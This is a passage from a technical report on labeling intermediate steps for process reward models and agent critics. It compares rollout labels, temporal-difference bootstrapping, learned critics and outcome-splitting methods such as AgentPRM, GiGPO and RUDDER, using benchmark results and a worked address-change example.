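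Labeling a 20-step run with 16 rollouts per step requires 320 continuations, or 304 if the last step uses the recorded outcome as its label. If each continuation is as long as the remainder of the original run, the agent takes 3,040 further actions. Temporal-difference labels, which the next section describes, need fewer tokens because they reuse a model's estimates for nearby states.

### The finishing policy is part of the label

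With a million rollouts from every step, the soft label would match the finishing policy's value almost exactly, but it could still disagree with a human judgement of the step. A bad step may get a high label because a strong policy recovers from it, and a good step may get a low label because a weak policy fails after it.

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured both effects with *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark of 3,400 model-written solutions to mathematics problems. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution or marked the whole solution correct. Ding and colleagues had four open models make eight rollouts from each step and took the first step with no successful rollouts as the predicted error. Each model also attempted every problem 16 times from scratch.

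Predictions that put the error too early occurred mostly on problems that the finishing model rarely solved. The pattern for late predictions depended more on the model. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the stronger of the two models that the paper plots, they occurred mostly on problems that it usually solved, presumably because it could repair the mistake and still reach the answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, they were more evenly spread. Even on problems that a model solved reliably, its labels tended to put the error near the right place but slightly late.

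*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two steps that a reward model trained on rollout labels scored wrongly. The model gave only 40 points out of 100 to a step that correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23. In another solution, it gave 89 to a step that treats 481 (13 × 37) as prime. Xie and colleagues attribute the first kind of error to rollouts that fail after a correct step, and the second to rollouts that later correct the mistake.

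A rollout can also reach the right answer without correcting an earlier mistake. In *ProcessBench*, 3.5% of the solutions with correct final answers to GSM8K problems contain a wrong step. The share is 18.8% for MATH and rises for olympiad problems, to 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. The solutions come from models of 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current models, but a rollout from any model counts as a success if its final answer matches, even when two mistakes cancel out.

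Whether any of this is a fault depends on what the trainer wants the labels to measure. If they should measure correctness, a high label for a wrong step is an error. Xie and colleagues argue that a step's correctness is a property of the reasoning and shouldn't depend on which policy finishes it.

If the aim is to estimate the finishing policy's value, the label needs no correction, because this policy does have a 0.45 chance of success from the wrong order's page. An agent choosing its next action needs to know what it can achieve from there, including by recovering from the mistake.

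The label can still describe a policy other than the one being trained. Xiong and colleagues kept their finishing policy fixed while the agent improved over up to four rounds, so later labels measured what an older agent could do. Choudhury instead gathers new runs from the current policy in each round. Setlur and colleagues deliberately use a second policy and add its estimated advantage to the step reward, since a policy that recovers from any mistake makes good and bad steps look alike.

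### Rollout labels against human labels

Xie and colleagues compared hard labels from seven finishing models with human labels on the test set that Lightman and colleagues collected. The hard labels agreed with the human labels on only 61% to 67% of steps, depending on the model. More capable models didn't help much. Among the general-purpose models, agreement was 61.0% with both 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, and 63.1% with 32 billion. If sampling noise or weak finishing models were the main problem, the largest model should have done noticeably better.

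Most studies measure the labels indirectly, by training a reward model on them and testing it on *ProcessBench*. The reward model scores every step, and the first score below a threshold counts as its predicted error. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example, sets the threshold at 0.5. If no score falls below it, the model has judged the solution correct. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

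$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_{\text{wrong}}\,a_{\text{right}}}{a_{\text{wrong}} + a_{\text{right}}},$$

where $a_{\text{wrong}}$ is the share of flawed solutions in which the model finds the exact first error and $a_{\text{right}}$ is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. A model that accepts everything gets 0, however many of the solutions are correct.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang and colleagues from Alibaba's Qwen team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on three kinds of step label. The first kind came from eight rollouts per step, the second from a larger language model's judgment of each step, and the third from human labels in the dataset of Lightman and colleagues. The last column gives the average accuracy on seven other benchmarks when the reward model picks one of eight answers.

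| Source of labels | Solutions | Average F1 | F1 on GSM8K | F1 on Omni-MATH | Accuracy, best of 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9% |

Rollout labels worked best on the school problems and worst on the olympiad problems. On Omni-MATH, the rollout-trained model found the error in 12.1% of flawed solutions and accepted only 54.4% of correct ones. This many false alarms would be expected if the finishing model often failed after good steps. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the judge had 72 billion parameters and the human labels covered different solutions, but the human labels gave better results with less than a third of the data.

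The order reverses in the last column, where only the final answer matters. That fits the idea that rollout labels predict eventual success rather than measure whether a step is correct. However, the differences are small, and a simple majority vote among the eight answers scored 66.2%, higher than all three models.

Zhang and colleagues found another sign that these models forecast success. The usual way to score a whole solution is to multiply its step scores or take the lowest, but for models trained on rollouts, the last step's score alone worked better. Each step's score already includes all the risk that remains at that point, so multiplying the scores counts the same risk several times. In the direct address change, the values are 0.55, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 1, and their product is 0.28 even though the run succeeded.

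### Labels without continuations

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, report an even lower score for rollout labels, an average F1 of 27.7. Their competing method, CPMI, doesn't generate any continuations. It asks how much a step $s_i$ raises the log-probability that a language model gives to the known correct answer $A$, compared with its effect on several wrong answers $\tilde{A}_m$. For a question $q$ and $M$ wrong answers, the score is

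$$r_i = \log\frac{p(A \mid q, s_i)}{p(A \mid q)} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q, s_i)}{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q)}.$$

A step scores $\log 2$ if it doubles the probability of the correct answer without changing the probabilities of the wrong ones, and 0 if it doubles them all. Lee and colleagues used four wrong answers per problem, most of which the model itself had produced.

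| Labels | Average F1 | Labelling time | Generated tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Eight rollouts per step | 27.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Rollouts plus a second policy's advantage | 36.6 | 117% | 238% |
| CPMI | 34.6 | 16% | 2% |
| CPMI with rollouts at the first step | 36.8 | 30% | 18% |

The second row is their version of Setlur and colleagues' method. A control that used random numbers instead of CPMI scores after the first step got 18.7, so the last row's result doesn't come from the rollouts alone.

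CPMI's advantage in quality is less certain than its advantage in efficiency. Lee and colleagues also measured how well each model ranks correct steps above incorrect ones on the MATH part of the benchmark, and the AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.759 for rollouts and 0.765 for CPMI. F1 is stricter because a single false alarm before the real error means the whole solution is scored as a miss, so models with similar rankings can have quite different F1 scores.

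Results from rollout labels also vary between studies. Lee and colleagues got 27.7 with 80,000 solutions, Xie and colleagues got 30.4 with 128,000, and Zhang and colleagues got 40.1 with 860,000. All three made eight rollouts per step. Their models and problems also differed, so the amount of data may not explain the whole range, but a comparison on one small dataset can make rollouts look worse than they would on a larger one.

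### Removing and tolerating label noise

The simplest remedy is to discard solutions whose labels look doubtful. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the rollouts and the language-model judge placed the first error at the same step, which left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A model trained on these did much better on *ProcessBench* than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The rollouts therefore made training more efficient but added little accuracy beyond the judge's labels. The team's final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 1.5 million solutions filtered from 3 million, scored 73.5 on *ProcessBench*.

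Soft and hard labels both gave a score of 40.2 in an earlier experiment without filtering, but hard labels were clearly better after filtering. Zhang and colleagues suggest that soft labels penalise correct steps on difficult problems, because the finishing model sometimes fails after them. They also tried requiring more than one of the eight rollouts to succeed before calling a step correct, and performance fell as the required number rose.

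*SCAN* tries to reduce the noise without a stronger judge. Ding and colleagues restrict their data to problems that the finishing model often solves, since its labels are more reliable there. Solutions with the right answer to such problems count as correct throughout, without any rollouts, and only solutions with wrong answers get rollouts at each step. For the steps just before the predicted error, the method then uses an adjusted soft label,

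$$\hat{y}_t = \min\left(\frac{V_t}{V_0},\, 1\right),$$

where $V_t$ is the success rate after step $t$ and $V_0$ is the same model's success rate on the whole problem. If a model solves a problem 60% of the time from scratch and 30% of the time after a certain step, that step gets 0.5. A step that leaves the success rate at 60% gets 1, so the model's general weakness no longer counts against it. The adjustment applies from two steps before the predicted error, to allow for labels that place the error slightly late. Earlier steps keep their hard labels.

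With 197,000 solutions, the resulting reward model reached an average F1 of 59.1, slightly above the 56.5 for human labels. (The paper's headline gain, from 19.9 to 59.1, is relative to the original language model acting as a judge, before any training on step labels.) The two reward models make different kinds of mistakes. On OlympiadBench, the *SCAN* model accepted only 47.8% of correct solutions, compared with 87.3% for the model trained on human labels, but it found more of the errors (44.2% against 35.7%). An agent that abandons every path with a low score would probably work better with fewer false alarms.

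Xie and colleagues use a judge only to read the continuations. If a successful rollout explicitly corrects the step being labeled, it doesn't count as a success for that step. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, agreement with human labels rose for every model used to finish the rollouts, in one case from 61.0% to 68.2%. In the address change example, every success after opening the wrong order involves going back, so this rule would lower that step's label from about 0.45 to 0. The new label correctly marks the step as a mistake, but it no longer estimates the step's value, meaning the chance of success after it.

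The same team then trains the reward model in rounds. Write $\tilde{y}_t$ for the current label of a step and $r_t$ for the model's score. After each round, the new label is

$$\tilde{y}_t^{\,\text{new}} = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } |r_t - \tilde{y}_t| > \delta \\ \tilde{y}_t & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with $\delta$ falling from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1. Reading the continuations raised the average F1 from 30.4 to 44.3, and the rounds of relabelling raised it to 57.4. Relabelling carries an obvious risk, because a confident mistake by the model becomes its next training target. Xie and colleagues reply that after the first correction, a strong disagreement is more likely to mean a bad label than a bad prediction. The results support them on these benchmarks, but the argument depends on having cleaned the labels first.

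### Counts, uncertainty and reliability

A soft label of 0.5 could mean one success in two attempts or eight in sixteen. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, keep the counts and train a model to predict two numbers for each step: the expected chance of success, $\mu$, and a concentration, $\kappa$, which is higher when the model is more certain. Together these define a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. The main training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that this distribution gives to the observed count:

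$$P(K) = \binom{N}{K}\,\frac{B\big(K + \mu\kappa,\; N - K + (1-\mu)\kappa\big)}{B\big(\mu\kappa,\; (1-\mu)\kappa\big)},$$

where $B$ is the Beta function. The standard deviation of the model's belief is $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)/(\kappa+1)}$. For a step with $\mu = 0.7$, that is 0.20 if $\kappa$ is 4 and 0.05 if $\kappa$ is 99. A search could then follow the more certain of two steps with equal scores, or spend extra rollouts on the less certain one.

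Minimizing cross-entropy against the observed fraction $K/N$ is equivalent to maximizing the binomial log-likelihood of the count, because the two differ only in sign, a constant and a factor of $N$. The best prediction is therefore already the average success rate, so Li and colleagues are only partly right that ordinary training treats the observed fraction as the true probability. A model can still overfit the noise in a small dataset, but the main gain from the Beta distribution is the estimate of reliability.

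The paper trained four models on image-based reasoning problems with 16 rollouts per step, then used each to choose among 16 answers. Average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher than with standard reward models. The selection rule also penalised solutions with many uncertain steps, so the gain reflects both the new loss and the new rule. The models were no worse than standard ones at finding wrong steps, but the paper doesn't claim they were better.

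In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers studied which labels to keep, using 565,096 solutions with hard labels from 16 rollouts per step. Only 3.57% of the steps had a negative label. They argue that a positive label based on very few successful rollouts often acts like a flipped label, because those rollouts succeeded by accident or by repairing an error later. The 81% figure above shows how easily such labels arise.

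To test this, they compared two subsets, each a quarter of the data. One contained the solutions with the lowest average success rates. The other favoured solutions that mixed positive and negative steps, and had a higher average success rate (0.72 versus 0.60). The shares of negative steps were similar, 12.6% and 11.0%, but the mixed subset trained a better model. Models trained on either subset still beat one trained on a random quarter, so the benefit of more negative examples outweighed any harm from low success rates.

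The researchers then ranked solutions by how evenly their labels were mixed and by the average success rate of their positive steps. The top 10% of the data matched the full dataset's performance on a human-labelled benchmark. Filtering leaves doubtful solutions out, whereas a stricter threshold turns doubtful positive labels into negative ones, many of which may be wrong. The result therefore need not contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding that a single success should be enough for a positive label.

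### Tasks that an agent cannot rewind

*ProcessBench* contains only mathematics problems, so its scores don't measure how accurate rollout labels are for agents. People have labelled separate benchmarks for that. Rollouts also require the trainer to return to a state as often as necessary, which agent tasks don't allow. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* concludes that long runs, irreversible actions and random responses from the environment together make rollouts infeasible at scale.

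The trainer needs to run rollouts in a copy of the shop, where cancelling an order has no real consequences. In a live account, the first rollout to save the new address would change the starting point for the second, and a rollout that cancelled the order would prevent any more from starting at the same step. Similarly, eight rollouts from a draft message could send eight emails. A folder of code is usually easy to copy, but restoring a saved copy of the agent's own computer doesn't restore a website's database or retrieve a message from someone else's inbox.

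Random responses raise a separate problem, which concerns what the label describes. Suppose a click loads the next page 80% of the time, leaving the agent with a 0.9 chance of success, and otherwise times out, leaving it with 0.4. The click is worth

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.80.$$

Rollouts from the state after the click estimate either 0.9 or 0.4, depending on what happened in the recorded run. These values are accurate for the two states, but neither is the value of the click. To estimate the click's value, the trainer must restore the state *before* the click and repeat the click in every rollout. Choudhury's averages estimate it without this step because they combine all the runs in which the agent took the same action, whatever the environment did next.

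Randomness doesn't increase the standard error beyond what the formula above gives, as long as the rollouts are independent. On a live website they may not be. If the site is down for ten minutes, all eight rollouts may fail together, and a good step will get a label of 0.

Rollout labels for agents have so far succeeded in settings that avoid most of these difficulties. Xiong and colleagues used expert runs of at most 10 turns in the shopping and database tasks and 20 in the text game, and all three environments were simulations. Even there, the rollouts took so much computation that they also trained a model to predict the step scores, which they report is a workable substitute.

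## Learned values and ways of dividing the outcome among steps

If an agent can't return to an earlier state, a trainer has to work with recorded runs. The outcome of one run is a noisy label for an intermediate state. But a model trained on many runs estimates the value of every state, and the trainer can use the estimate for one state in the label of the state before it, which is called *bootstrapping*.

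### One backward pass

Write $\hat{V}(s)$ for the model's current estimate of the chance of success from state $s$. If action $a_t$ takes the agent from $s_{t-1}$ to $s_t$, the *temporal-difference error* (TD error) of that action is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat{V}(s_t) - \hat{V}(s_{t-1}),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for the step and $\gamma$ is the discount. The estimate for a finished run is 0, because no reward remains. In most agent tasks $r_t$ is 0 until the end, so without a discount the TD error is the change in the model's estimate. For the last action, it is the outcome minus the estimate just before it.

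To compute labels, the trainer starts at the end of the run and works backwards. The label for the state before the last action is the outcome, $R$. Each earlier state gets a mixture of the model's estimate for the next state and the label that the next state has just received:

$$y_t = (1-\lambda)\,\hat{V}(s_{t+1}) + \lambda\, y_{t+1}.$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight this run's outcome gets relative to the model's estimates. Here is the pass for the last three steps of the eight-step address change (open the form, type the address, save), with made-up estimates for a half-trained model.

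| State | True value | Model's estimate | Label, λ = 0 | Label, λ = 0.5 | Label, λ = 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Right order's page | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.675 | 1 |
| Address form | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Address typed | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When $\lambda$ is 1, every label is a copy of the outcome. When $\lambda$ is 0, only the last row is labelled with the outcome, and each other row is labelled with the model's estimate for the row below it. The right order's page then gets 0.50, further from the truth than the model's own estimate for that page, because the model underestimates the address form. The intermediate setting does better on both upper rows in this example, though other estimates could easily have favoured a different $\lambda$.

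*Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE) expresses the same calculation as credit for actions. Each action gets its own TD error plus the later ones, with another factor of $\lambda$ for each step of delay:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With a discount $\gamma$, the factor is $\gamma\lambda$. For $\lambda = 0.5$ and no discount, opening the form gets $-0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.25 \times 0.30 = 0.075$. Adding the estimate for the page before it, 0.60, gives the label 0.675 in the table.

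Bootstrapping is most useful for states that few runs visit. The wrong order's page appears in only one of the three address-change runs, and that run succeeded, so copying the outcome gives the page a label of 1. With $\lambda = 0$, its label is instead the model's estimate for the orders page, where the agent went next. If the model has been trained on enough runs to estimate the orders page's value at about 0.55, the label for the wrong order's page is close to its true value of 0.45, without any new rollouts.

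The drawback is that the model's errors enter its own training targets. If the model overestimates one page, the label of the page before it rises, and training then spreads the error to earlier pages. Low values of $\lambda$ also delay learning, because the outcome has to correct the estimates for late states before those estimates can correct the ones for early states.

### AgentPRM's two losses

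Xi and colleagues use bootstrapped labels to train AgentPRM. They record 16 complete runs per task and compute the labels with $\lambda = 0.95$, using the reward model's own predictions as the estimates. Let $e_t$ be the model's prediction after step $t$ minus its label. Up to constant factors, the training loss is

$$\sum_t \Big[\, e_t^2 + \beta\,(e_t - e_{t-1})^2 \Big],$$

with $\beta = 1$ in the experiments. The first term fits the values ("promise") and the second fits the changes in value between neighbouring steps ("progress").

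The labels for the changes are differences between the value labels, so the second term adds no information about the task. It changes which errors add the most to the loss. If the model overestimates two neighbouring steps by 0.1 each, the difference between them is correct and the second term is zero. If it overestimates one by 0.1 and underestimates the next by 0.1, the second term is 0.04, four times the first term for either step. This emphasis makes sense for a search, which needs to identify the action that improves the situation. Removing the second term lowered performance with every sampling strategy that Xi and colleagues tried.

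AgentPRM tests the reward models on WebShop, the grid world BabyAI and the crafting game TextCraft. In its beam search, the agent keeps eight partial runs and tries eight actions from each. With a 3-billion-parameter model on WebShop, AgentPRM reached 76.0% success, while a model trained on copied outcomes reached 54.5%. The gap is surprisingly large given how little the labels rely on bootstrapping. WebShop runs have at most six rounds, so with $\lambda = 0.95$ the run's own outcome makes up roughly four fifths of the weight in even the first step's label. The loss on changes may therefore account for much of the improvement.

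The paper also compares its labels with rollout labels.

| Task | Sampled tokens for rollout labels (bootstrapped = 1) | Beam search, rollout labels | Beam search, bootstrapped labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WebShop | 1.9 | 70.5 | 76.0 |
| BabyAI | 2.8 | 88.3 | 89.8 |
| School mathematics | 1.5 | 70.1 | 73.4 |

The token savings are convincing, but the difference in quality is harder to interpret. The rollout method used hard labels from 16 continuations per step, which mark many poor states as good. Its data also came from one original run per task, so it covered far fewer different states than the 16 runs used for bootstrapping. Soft labels from more runs would have been a stronger baseline.

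The test sets were small too, with 100 tasks for WebShop and 90 for BabyAI. The WebShop gap of 5.5 points is about one standard error if the two results are independent. *ATTNSR* (discussed at the end of this section) tests an adapted form of AgentPRM on the household game ALFWorld, where it reached 92.0% success, compared with 91.2% for ordinary training on outcomes.

AgentPRM's labels don't require resetting the environment to an earlier state, but beam search does, because it tries several actions from the same state. An agent working on a live system would need to use the scores differently.

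### Software repair without saved states

*Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) studies that situation. The agent repairs programs inside a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files and running processes. Tools for saving a container can lose shared memory and break the links between background processes. Replaying the earlier commands in a new container takes time and may not reproduce the state, because some commands depend on the clock, scheduling or outside systems.

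They therefore trained a *critic*, a model that estimates $Q^\pi(s,a)$, on 80,000 recorded runs. Several versions of the policy had produced these runs, and an action's value depends on which version finishes the task, so the critic's prompt specifies the version it is evaluating. At each turn, the agent proposes four actions, the critic scores them, and the agent carries out only the highest-scoring one, so no action has to be undone.

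On 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, this one-step lookahead raised the success rate from 16.2% to 26.8%, averaged over ten repetitions. Also using the critic to choose among ten complete runs raised it to 41.7%. The critic also helped an agent based on GPT-4o, which had produced none of the training runs, but lookahead raised that agent's success rate by less, from 22.0% to 27.2%.

Zainullina and colleagues varied $\lambda$ and measured how well the resulting critics guided the lookahead. A value of 0.7 worked best, beating both copied outcomes ($\lambda = 1$) and pure one-step bootstrapping ($\lambda = 0$). Performance fell when they trained the critic on less data. They suspect this was partly because the bootstrapped estimates had too little training time to settle.

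In a separate comparison of discount factors, using critics trained without bootstrapping, success rose as $\gamma$ approached 1. Lower values led to shorter runs in which the agent skipped steps such as reproducing the bug or testing the repair. This is unsurprising, because a lower $\gamma$ penalises extra steps more. If a test takes two extra steps and $\gamma$ is 0.9, it must raise the chance of success from 60% to about 74% to avoid lowering the discounted score. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, about 61% is enough.

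The search also raised the critic's average scores on runs that failed. Choosing the highest of four imperfect scores tends to select overestimates. Zainullina and colleagues recommend retraining the critic on the failures the search finds.

### The OpenHands critics

OpenHands is an open-source coding agent. Wang (2025), in *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, describes a critic trained with what the post calls a temporal-difference objective. The formula is

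$$r_t = \gamma\, r_{t+1}, \qquad \gamma = 0.99,$$

starting from 1 if the finished repair passes the tests and 0 otherwise. This is plain backward discounting, and the critic's own estimates play no part in it.

Using this critic to choose among five attempts raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 60.6% to 66.4%. The critic compares complete runs, and the label for the end of a run is its outcome. So the result shows that the critic can predict success, but it hardly tests the labels for intermediate steps.

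A later OpenHands critic, described in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), scores whole *segments* instead of individual steps. Each segment runs from a user's request to the agent's announcement that it has finished. In real use, several segments often contribute to one code change, and the only clear outcome is whether the project accepts that change. The researchers divide credit for this outcome among the segments according to *code survival*, the share of a segment's lines that remain in the accepted version.

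Only 4% of about 152,000 segments had a survival label. A language model therefore annotated all of them for 24 features, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated user, and the critic learned to predict these features along with survival. The table shows how often each critic chose a correct repair from eight attempts, on 148 SWE-bench problems where some attempts had succeeded and others had failed.

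| Critic's training | Correct selections |
|---|---:|
| Benchmark runs only | 45.6% |
| Random choice, no critic | 57.9% |
| Code survival | 63.6% |
| Code survival and behaviour features | 73.8% |

The critic trained only on benchmark runs did worse than chance on a benchmark. The survival-only critic beat random choice on runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 but fell below it on runs by Claude Opus 4.5, while the critic with behaviour features helped on both. Sparse outcomes evidently let the model learn cues specific to one agent. The behaviour features seem to have reduced that problem by describing behaviour directly.

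### Shares that add up to the outcome

Another family of methods treats the outcome as a total to divide. The origin is RUDDER (2018), by Arjona-Medina and colleagues. It trains a model to predict the final return from the part of a run that has happened so far, and credits each step with the change in that prediction:

$$c_t = g(s_{0:t}) - g(s_{0:t-1}),$$

where $g(s_{0:t})$ is the prediction after step $t$. If the prediction jumps when the agent finds a key, the key gets the credit, even if the door is a hundred steps away. Like changes in value, the credits add up to the last prediction minus the first.

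SPA-RL (2025) adapts the idea to language-model agents. As Zhang's survey describes it, a small neural network assigns each state a progress score $p_t$ between 0 and 1, and the credit for a step is $p_t - p_{t-1}$. The network is far smaller than a language-model critic, so it adds almost no computation to training. *T2SPO* (2026) avoids this extra training by giving past successful runs as examples to a frozen TabPFN regressor, a model already trained to make predictions from small tables of data. T2SPO's success rates on ALFWorld and WebShop exceed previously reported results for GRPO, which gives every step the same credit.

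The credits assigned to individual actions can be wrong even when their total is correct. The table shows four ways to assign fixed credits to the actions in the address change.

| Source of credit | Equal shares | Last action only | Mistake rewarded | True changes in value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Open the orders page | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Open the wrong order | 0 | 0 | **0.30** | −0.10 |
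| Go back | 0 | 0 | **−0.30** | 0.10 |
| Open the right order | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Visit the help page | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open the address form | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Type the address | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Save | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Cancel the order | −0.80 | 0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |

Every column gives a total of 1 to the direct run, 1 to the eight-step run and 0 to the run that ended in cancellation. Fitting a model to these totals alone therefore gives no basis for choosing between the columns, even though one of them rewards the wrong order and penalises going back. More varied runs rule out some divisions, but when two actions always occur together, such as a wrong click and going back, the data determine only the sum of their credits.

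This is consistent with the theorem of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie that learning from run totals is statistically about as easy as learning from step rewards, because the theorem concerns the quality of the final policy. If the step rewards add up to the correct total for every possible run, then the average total is also correct for every policy, so policies are ranked correctly. But the individual step rewards can still mislead a search that has to choose the next click.

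RUDDER's rule narrows the choice of how to divide the outcome because a prediction after step $t$ can use only what has happened by then. If every prediction were the true chance of success, the credits would be the true changes in value. The accuracy of the credits therefore depends on the predictions in the middle of the run, and their sum can't be used to check those predictions. Linear progress labels, for example, increase by $1/T$ at each step, and these increments also add up to exactly 1 in every successful run.

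### Comparing actions from the same state

When several recorded runs pass through the same state, a trainer can compare what happened after each action. Feng and colleagues built the training algorithm GiGPO (2025) on this idea. It samples a group of runs for one task, collects all the visits to each repeated state, and credits an action with its discounted return minus the average for that state:

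$$A(s, a_i) = G_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} G_j,$$

where $G_i$ is the discounted return after visit $i$ and $n$ is the number of visits. (The algorithm may also divide by the standard deviation.) It adds this credit to the usual comparison between whole runs. The calculation needs no critic and no fresh rollouts.

In the two successful address changes, the agent acts from the orders page three times. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the returns are 0.73 and 0.66 for opening the right order and 0.53 for opening the wrong one. Subtracting their average, 0.64, gives +0.09 and +0.02 for the right order and −0.11 for the wrong one. The wrong click scores lower even though both runs succeeded, because it led to a longer route.

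The agent also opened the right order in the failed run, but that run's return is 0 because of the later cancellation. Including it lowers the average to 0.48, and opening the wrong order now gets +0.05 while opening the right one averages −0.02. A few visits are not enough to separate the effect of a click from everything that happens after it.

The method also assumes that matching states are equivalent. Two visits to an identical-looking page may differ in what the agent has learned or changed elsewhere. Requiring the full history to match avoids this error, but then almost no states repeat. If a state is visited only once, its average return equals the return from that visit, so its credit is zero and only the comparison between whole runs remains.

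*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested GiGPO with different limits on the number of turns. In FrozenLake, a small grid world, GiGPO performed more consistently than GRPO, particularly under tight limits. On BFCL, a set of tasks that require calls to software tools, the two performed about equally. One would expect this if grid positions repeat often and tool conversations rarely do.

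The search experiments in *TRACE* are less favourable to GiGPO (which the paper writes as "GiGRPO"). It scored below GRPO on all four benchmarks with both model sizes. On BrowseComp-Plus, which tests long searches in a fixed collection of documents, the smaller model scored 27.7% with GiGPO and 30.0% with GRPO. A lack of repeated states would explain why GiGPO did no better than GRPO, but not why it did worse, since the two methods should then behave much alike. Neither study counted repeated states, so this explanation is a guess.

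### The ratio between two policies

The remaining methods look for step credit inside a language model. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* starts from a common form of reinforcement learning, which maximises reward but penalises the policy for moving away from a *reference policy*, usually the model before training. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy under this objective satisfies

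$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\tilde{A}^*(s,a)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\tilde{A}^*$ is the advantage under the penalised objective. Taking logarithms gives what the paper calls the *progress advantage*:

$$\tilde{A}^*(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

An action gets a positive score if training made it more likely. Suppose the reference policy opens the right order 40% of the time and the trained policy does so 80% of the time. The right order scores $\beta \log 2 = 0.69\beta$, and the wrong one scores $-1.10\beta$ because its probability fell from 60% to 20%. The formula also holds when the environment responds randomly, because the best policy accounts for the possible responses.

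These scores differ slightly from the advantage defined at the start of the report. Ordinary advantages average to zero over the policy's actions, but these average to $0.8 \times 0.69\beta - 0.2 \times 1.10\beta = 0.33\beta$. The penalty changes the baseline, so an action with a small positive score isn't necessarily better than usual.

The formula depends on the trained policy being the exact optimum for the chosen reference. The paper applies it to public models, using their published base versions as references, although companies often train the base model on demonstrations first and rarely release that intermediate model. The researchers acknowledge that outsiders can hardly check whether a public model is near the optimum.

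Despite this, using the score to choose among eight attempts raised average success on four agent benchmarks above that of the average attempt, from 33.1% to 38.8% for Gemma4-4B and from 54.7% to 62.1% for Qwen3.5-9B. Most of the gain came from WebShop and an airline customer-service test. On the other two benchmarks, the selected runs were no better than a single run in which the model always chose its most likely next token. The researchers also picked the best way of combining token scores for each task, although a single fixed rule still beat the competing methods.

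In a controlled experiment, researchers trained a small model on the puzzle game Sokoban, so that they knew its true reference, and had it attempt each of 64 puzzles 128 times. The score selected a successful attempt for every puzzle when it used the true reference, but beat random selection by only 4.1 percentage points when it used the public base model instead.

Zhu and colleagues found evidence that the ratio does not measure the quality of each step. They put a base model and its GRPO-trained version in the same states and compared their next actions. The trained version chose better actions in only 42.8% of states in FrozenLake, where the true value of each action can be calculated, and in 46.8% of states in a programming task. Its advantage appeared mainly after mistakes. When the researchers inserted a wrong action first, these figures rose to 65.7% and 67.3%.

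If training had reached the optimum, it should have shifted probability towards better actions in ordinary states too. These models evidently had not reached it, so a score based on what training made more likely would favour some worse actions. Zhu and colleagues also summed the log-ratios over successful runs in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The totals reached about 228 for the trained model's runs but only 26 for the base model's, so part of the ratio seems to reflect which model wrote the run.

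### The probability of the known answer

*TRACE* uses a frozen copy of the initial model to measure whether each tool call makes the correct answer easier to predict. After $k$ calls, let $\bar{\ell}_k$ be the average log-probability per token that this copy gives to the known answer. The remaining gap and the credit for the next call are

$$d_k = -\bar{\ell}_k + \epsilon, \qquad \delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}},$$

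where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, 0.1 in training, that limits the credit when the gap is nearly closed. Halving $d_k$ earns $\log 2$ wherever it happens in the run. Using the ratio makes late progress count. A fall in $-\bar{\ell}$ from 5.1 to 5.0 earns 0.02, while a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 earns 0.41, although the raw change is the same.

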